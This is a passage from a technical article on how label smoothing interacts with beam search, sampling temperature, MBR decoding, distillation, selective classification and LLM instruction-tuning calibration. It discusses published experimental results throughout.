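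In the English-to-French test, BLEU was 30.3 with neither correction, 31.2 with the best length exponent alone and 31.4 with coverage alone. Adding length normalisation to coverage did not improve the score, and setting both parameters to 1 lowered it to 27.2. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), coverage gave no further gain once the length penalty was large enough. One well-tuned correction therefore seems to be enough for translation.

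Coverage has a clearer advantage in speech recognition with a language model. Chorowski and Jaitly compared three remedies on a smoothed recogniser. Restricting the end token prevented early stops but not omissions in the middle, and it wasn't enough with wide beams. A length reward and a coverage reward both improved results as the beam widened, but the length reward caused more inserted words and a higher error rate overall. The coverage reward counts the slices of audio whose total attention exceeds 0.5. Each slice counts only once, so repeating part of the recording doesn't increase the reward.

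Earlier recognisers with a length reward tended to loop over parts of the recording, but this one did not. Chorowski and Jaitly suggest that smoothing helped by lowering the probability the model gives each correct character. If so, the same effect that shortens outputs also kept the length reward from making them endless.

### Before widening a beam

A wider beam is sometimes the right choice. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation model that cut off long single words in the middle at a beam width of 4. Widening the beam to 8 removed these errors from the test set, because the complete words stayed in the beam long enough to outscore the fragments. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages, and roughly half of them benefited from a beam width of 7. An average over all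 languages would hide this, so it makes sense to choose the width separately for each language.

The first test is to score the empty output, which takes only one decoder step per validation sentence. If the empty output often scores higher than the beam's current output, a wider beam is likely to return more empty or truncated text. The next step is to decode at the current and wider beam widths and compare the number of empty outputs and, separately for short and long inputs, the ratio of output length to reference length. If outputs get shorter with the wider beam, the length correction needs retuning at that width, and the stopping rule has to match the correction.

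An output of normal length can still be bad. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a copy of the source sentence is about as long as a translation, so length normalisation can't remove it. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams also produced more output in the wrong language, much of it nearly copied from the source. A multilingual system therefore needs a language check and a count of words shared with the source. The developers of the Nawatl translator also rerun a fixed set of single words, long words and short clauses after every model conversion, which would catch truncations that an average score can miss.

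## When to smooth and when not to

Label smoothing is a good default for a translator or speech recogniser that uses greedy decoding or an ordinary beam search. These methods follow only the most probable tokens, so the little probability that smoothing gives to thousands of unsuitable ones rarely matters. The gain may be small if the model already uses dropout, and very wide beams need the length checks described above. Smoothing can do serious damage when the model's probabilities are used for something else, such as drawing random samples, training a second model or deciding which outputs to reject.

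### Random sampling

Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so it can produce several different translations of one sentence, which beam search does poorly. A model meant for sampling should be trained on hard targets. If only a smoothed model is available, sampling should use a temperature below 1.

If a model trained with α = 0.1 fits its smoothed targets perfectly, a tenth of the tokens sampled from it come from the probability that smoothing spread evenly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, nearly all of these are unsuitable. A 20-token sample has only a 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 probability of containing none of them, so 88% of samples contain at least one arbitrary token. The figure is 64% for α = 0.05 and 99% for α = 0.2. The decoder then has to continue from a prefix that includes the arbitrary token and is unlike the text it was trained on.

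Lowering the temperature removes these tokens quickly, because it reduces the smallest probabilities the most. For the same ideal model with α = 0.1:

| Temperature | Arbitrary tokens per step | 20-token samples with at least one | What a 60:40 choice between two good words becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% | 60:40 |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 42% | 61:39 |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 9% | 62:38 |
| 0.5 | 0.00004% | below 0.001% | 69:31 |

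In this ideal case, a temperature of 0.8 removes most of the noise and hardly changes the balance between good alternatives. Subtracting α/V from every probability, as Liang and colleagues did for beam search, would in theory remove all the noise and keep the 60:40 split.

Trained models show the same problem. Meister and colleagues sampled from their convolutional German-to-English models at a temperature of 1. Grouped from lowest to highest entropy, the models scored 26.0, 15.2, 11.3, 5.1 and 1.5 BLEU. With a beam of width 10, all five groups scored between 34.4 and 35.2.

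The score of 1.5 doesn't show the effect of ordinary smoothing, because the groups mix label smoothing with the confidence penalty and other regularisers in the same family, and the highest group has a normalised entropy above 0.75. With α = 0.1, a transformer trained on the same kind of data had an entropy of only 0.18. Meister and colleagues suggest that a lower temperature could fix the samples, but they didn't test this.

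Roberts and colleagues tested the usual strength, α = 0.1, in the comparison described earlier. The smoothed model's samples at a temperature of 1 were easier to tell from human translations than any other output they tested, including beam search output. The samples also contained far more punctuation than the references. Smoothing hardly changed beam search output, so a developer who looks only at that output won't notice the damage to the samples.

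A smoothed model can score well on diversity because its samples contain more mistakes. For example, the outputs "the green witch arrived" and "the green sorceress arrived" contain eight words, five of them distinct, so their distinct-1 score is 0.63. Replacing "sorceress" with "aardvark" leaves the score unchanged. Anyone who claims that smoothing makes a model more diverse should name the decoding method and temperature, and report the quality of the samples as well as their diversity.

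A model that has learned a range of alternatives can still produce repetitive output under beam search. When Roberts and colleagues sampled from the unsmoothed model at a temperature of 1, the word frequencies were close to those of human translations. The share of sentences copied from the source also nearly matched the training data, whereas beam search produced more copies.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

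Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the candidate that agrees best with the other candidates. It is separate from the training method with a similar name. The usual version has three steps:

1. Draw N random translations from the model.
2. Compare each one with all N, using a similarity score u such as BLEU.
3. Output the translation h with the highest average, (1/N) Σ_r u(h, r), where r runs over the N samples.

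If most samples resemble "the green witch arrived", a sample like "the aardvark arrived" has a low average similarity to the others and isn't chosen. But the method can only choose among the samples drawn, so it depends on their quality.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *DC-MBR*, trained English-to-German transformers at four smoothing strengths. They scored the translations with BLEURT, a neural network that estimates translation quality. "Cooled" means sampling at a temperature of 0.5:

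| α | Beam search | MBR, 10 samples | MBR, 10 samples, cooled | MBR, 50 samples | MBR, 50 samples, cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 | 67.9 | 52.1 | 69.4 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 24.0 | 68.3 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 17.1 | 68.3 | 21.0 | 69.8 |

Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered the score by 23 points with 10 samples and 17 points with 50. More samples help because they raise the chance of drawing at least one without arbitrary tokens. In Yan and colleagues' example of a 30-token sentence, a perfectly smoothed model assigns only 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% probability to the reference. If 4% of samples are free of arbitrary tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 35% with 10 samples and 89% with 50. At α = 0.2, it is only 6% with 50 samples.

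The unsmoothed model has the best score in every column, including beam search, so there is little reason to smooth a model intended for MBR decoding. If a model has already been trained with smoothing, cooling recovers nearly all of the loss. Cooling also saves computation because it requires fewer samples, and MBR decoding compares every sample with every other. The unsmoothed model needed 100 comparisons per sentence to reach 68.8 with cooling and 2,500 to reach 68.7 without it.

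MBR decoding's lead over beam search is probably smaller than it looks, because Yan and colleagues used BLEURT both to choose the MBR translations and to grade them. This advantage can't explain the collapse of the smoothed models, since the uncooled MBR scores had it too.

Yan and colleagues also argue that cooling is equivalent to training with less smoothing. For a model that fits its targets perfectly and has one correct token at each step, the temperature that turns a strength of α₁ into α₂ is

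T = log((V − 1)(1 − α₁)/α₁) / log((V − 1)(1 − α₂)/α₂)

The paper's main text states the result without the factor V − 1, which appears in the appendix. To reduce α from 0.1 to 0.01 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the full formula gives T = 0.84, while the shortened one gives 0.48. A temperature of 0.5 therefore does far more than undo α = 0.1. It also sharpens choices between good words, which the equivalence doesn't cover because it assumes a single correct token. This may be why lowering the temperature helped even the unsmoothed model.

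A lower sampling temperature isn't always better. When Yan and colleagues drew 250 samples from the unsmoothed model, only milder temperatures, such as 0.6 or 0.8, improved on ordinary sampling. They also tested mBART-50, a pretrained translation model, in ten language directions. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raised the average BLEURT score from 71.5 to 74.0 with 10 samples, but only from 74.5 to 75.0 with 50, and three directions got worse.

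Samples used as candidates can have a different temperature from those used for comparison. In a test with α = 0.1 and 10 samples, cooling the candidates changed the score by about 20 points. Tuning the temperature of the comparison samples added about 1.5 more, and the lowest temperature was not the best for them. Candidates need to be good, while the comparison set also needs enough variety to represent the range of acceptable translations.

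### Teaching a smaller model

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the reference alone. After "the green", a teacher trained on hard targets might give "sorceress" a probability of 0.05 and "aardvark" almost none, so the student learns that "sorceress" is a reasonable alternative. Uniform smoothing weakens this distinction by pushing both words towards the same probability, so it is safer to train the teacher on hard targets and use dropout to limit overfitting.

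Müller and colleagues first noticed the problem in networks that recognise handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard targets and dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing was better, at 0.59%, but its student was worse, at 0.91%. The second teacher was also trained without dropout, so smoothing may not account for the whole difference.

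Their second experiment varied the smoothing strength of a 56-layer teacher for CIFAR-10, a small ten-class photograph dataset. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy at strengths up to 0.6, but students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse. Students of the hard-target teacher beat that baseline at every temperature tested.

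Müller and colleagues looked at the layer just before the output to see what information the teacher had lost. When the network was trained with hard targets, images of one class formed a broad cluster, and some lay closer to a second class than others did. With label smoothing, the clusters were tight and about equally far apart, so a dog that looked like a cat got nearly the same scores as any other dog.

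"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" estimates how much the difference between a teacher network's scores for two classes reveals about which of 600 training images was the input. The value is at most log 600 = 6.4 nats, if every image gives a distinct difference, and is log 2 = 0.69 if the difference reveals only the class. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, to slightly above 0.69. By then, a student network could learn little more from the teacher's scores than from the labels.

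It is less clear how smoothing affects distillation in translation. Müller and colleagues point out that their image networks classified almost every training example correctly, while a translation model predicts only about 80% of the tokens in its training data. A student can therefore learn mistakes from a translation teacher trained with or without smoothing. A translation model also can't keep 30,000 tokens equally far apart in a space of 512 dimensions. Müller and colleagues did not test distillation for translation, and researchers were still debating in 2022 whether smoothing and distillation are compatible.

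Reich and colleagues trained successful translation students from an ensemble that had itself been trained on hard targets. This fits the advice not to smooth a teacher, but it doesn't show that a smoothed ensemble would have failed. They did smooth the reference half of the student's target, which is less of a concern because no other model has to learn from the student's probabilities. Smoothing the teacher should also matter less if the student trains only on the teacher's finished translations, because those don't include the teacher's probabilities for other words.

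### Refusing uncertain cases

In selective classification, a system accepts confident outputs and sends the rest to a person. Like flagging errors, this depends on wrong outputs getting lower confidence than correct ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. For this use, it is best to train without label smoothing or to replace the softmax confidence with a corrected score.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, changing only the smoothing strength between runs. When the networks accepted every prediction, smoothing could slightly reduce the error rate. As they accepted fewer predictions, the smoothed networks had higher error rates than the unsmoothed ones, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. When errors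 on ImageNet were limited to 1%, the smoothed classifiers could accept almost no images.

The damage was greater on unfamiliar data. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same objects, which the classifier had not trained on, and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions:

| α | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches | Errors among all accepted images |
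|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

At first sight, smoothing shouldn't change the ranking at all. A model that fits its smoothed targets perfectly keeps every prediction in the same order. But real models fit some inputs better than others, and smoothing treats the two kinds differently. Xia and colleagues show that it changes the gradient on a token's or class's score by

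α · (t − 1/V)

where t is the true probability of that token or class, and V is the number of possible ones. Suppose two predictions have the same confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other only 40%. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, smoothing adds 0.095 to the first gradient and 0.040 to the second. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it pushes down the top score of the reliable prediction more than twice as hard. The unreliable one can end up looking more certain.

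In theory, MaxSup, the label smoothing variant that penalises the highest score whether or not it is correct, would remove this imbalance. It is therefore worth testing for rejection, though its published accuracy gains are small.

The correction that Xia and colleagues recommend, called logit normalisation, needs no retraining. It first subtracts the mean score from every score and then uses

confidence = highest score / (Σ_k |score k|^p)^(1/p)

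The power p comes from a search on validation data. Suppose one prediction has the centred scores 4, 2, −2, −2 and −2, and another has 2.67 and four scores of −0.67. Both have a softmax confidence of 0.875. With p = 2, the new confidence is 0.71 for the first and 0.89 for the second. The first has a higher top score, but its second-highest score is also closer to the top.

In smoothed networks, wrong predictions tended to have higher top scores than correct ones with the same softmax confidence. Normalisation uses this difference to rank the wrong predictions lower. It greatly improved rejection for smoothed networks but did little for those trained on hard targets, where right and wrong predictions had similar top scores. With normalisation, a smoothed classifier can therefore keep any gain in accuracy and still reject its mistakes well.

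The gradient argument depends only on the loss, so it should apply to next-token predictions too. But the main experiments used only images, and a translation model also has to combine the confidence of many tokens into one score. A direct test for speech or translation would be to reject the least confident 10% of each model's outputs, with and without smoothing, and compare the WER or translation quality of the rest. The test should include unfamiliar speakers or subjects, since the damage was greatest on sketches in the image experiments.

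### Fine-tuning large language models

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model to follow requests, using examples with good answers. It often makes the model overconfident. Smoothing with α = 0.1 is worth trying if the model has to give reliable probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as the options in a multiple-choice question.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with a dropout rate of 0.1. The table gives results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

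| Training data | Model | ECE, α = 0 | ECE, α = 0.1 | Accuracy, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 0.134 | 0.094 | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.073 | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.125 | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
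| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 0.071 | 0.014 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 0.038 | 0.016 | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 0.353 | 0.016 | 54.1% | 54.2% |

Calibration error fell in all nine comparisons, and accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. Huang and colleagues also trained with smoothing strengths up to 0.5, but their main results compare only 0 and 0.1, so those results don't show which strength is best.

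#### Vocabulary size

Huang and colleagues attribute the weak effect of smoothing on the smaller Llama 3 models to short vectors and a large vocabulary. They argue from a limit on how sharp a prediction can be. The output layer computes scores from a vector of D numbers. If its weights and those numbers are bounded in size, the top score can exceed all the others by at most about ρ√D, where ρ combines the two bounds.

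The limit is mathematically sound, but it holds for a fixed ρ, and training can increase ρ. Gemma 2 2B also fits the explanation poorly. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and vectors of only 2,304 numbers, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the cap that Gemma 2 puts on its scores, which they say lets small models become overconfident. But a cap can only narrow the gap between scores, which by their own formula should make the predictions flatter. The calibration error after a short trial run is a better guide to whether to smooth than vocabulary size.

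A large vocabulary creates a memory problem, which the kernel described earlier largely solves. In the same test, Liger, another memory-saving program, used 5,349 MB, more than four times as much as that kernel, and took 155 ms, about twice as long.

#### Other languages and stronger smoothing

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested instruction-tuned models in languages that the instruction data mostly didn't cover. Fine-tuning could raise a model's confidence in such a language without making it more accurate. Yoruba was one example, and label smoothing prevented much of the increase in confidence.

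On GlobalMMLU, which has questions in 42 languages, Gemma 2 had an average ECE of 0.051 before fine-tuning. Training on OpenHermes raised it to 0.317 with hard targets but lowered it to 0.044 with label smoothing at α = 0.1. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.071 with hard targets and to 0.032 with smoothing. In both models, accuracy after fine-tuning was almost the same with and without smoothing.

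A second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. Llama's accuracy on it was higher with smoothing, at 35.0% versus 25.9% after training on OpenHermes and 32.2% versus 20.8% after training on Alpaca. These gains are hard to attribute to smoothing, because the corresponding GlobalMMLU scores differ by only 0.1 points.

The paper describes the benefit as consistent across individual languages, but its detailed results include clear exceptions. These are for Mistral-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca and tested on GlobalMMLU:

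| Language | ECE, α = 0 | ECE, α = 0.1 | ECE, α = 0.2 | Accuracy, α = 0 | Accuracy, α = 0.1 | Accuracy, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.234 | 0.158 | 0.164 | 54.4% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| German | 0.204 | 0.183 | 0.257 | 44.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| Czech | 0.196 | 0.231 | 0.285 | 41.9% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Arabic | 0.331 | 0.216 | 0.176 | 30.5% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| Amharic | 0.144 | 0.204 | 0.321 | 24.9% | 25.5% | 24.5% |

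In Czech and Amharic, even α = 0.1 made calibration worse. Raising α to 0.2 lowered accuracy in English by 8 points. The same model lost at most about one point in English at α = 0.2 when trained on the other two datasets, so the 8-point drop may come from one bad training run. Even so, it is a good reason to check each language separately and to start with 0.1.

### From language models to encoder-decoders

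The loss and its gradient are the same with or without an encoder, because the encoder only adds information to the context. The findings on memory use and noise in random samples therefore apply to sequence-to-sequence models too. The calibration results apply less well, because the 2026 study computes probabilities over a few answer options, while a translation model chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step and its mistakes affect later steps. Neither study reports BLEU, WER or the effect of beam search.

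Language models and translation models also differ in how they are trained and tested. A pretrained language model is often well calibrated before instruction tuning, and its test questions differ from the tuning data. Many translation models are trained from scratch, with repeated passes over one corpus, and tested on similar text. The lack of an accuracy gain from smoothing on multiple-choice questions is therefore no reason to expect the same in translation.

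The closest parallel is fine-tuning a pretrained encoder-decoder such as Whisper or NLLB-200 on a few languages. The model could become overconfident in languages left out of fine-tuning, as the language models did in Yoruba. Measuring ECE in some of those languages before and after fine-tuning, with and without smoothing, would show whether this happens and whether smoothing prevents it.

The translation results also suggest a risk for language models, which usually generate text by sampling. A model fine-tuned with α = 0.1 could do well on multiple-choice questions and still insert arbitrary tokens into its longer answers. Before using such a model, it makes sense to sample a few hundred answers at the intended temperature and compare them with answers from an unsmoothed version.
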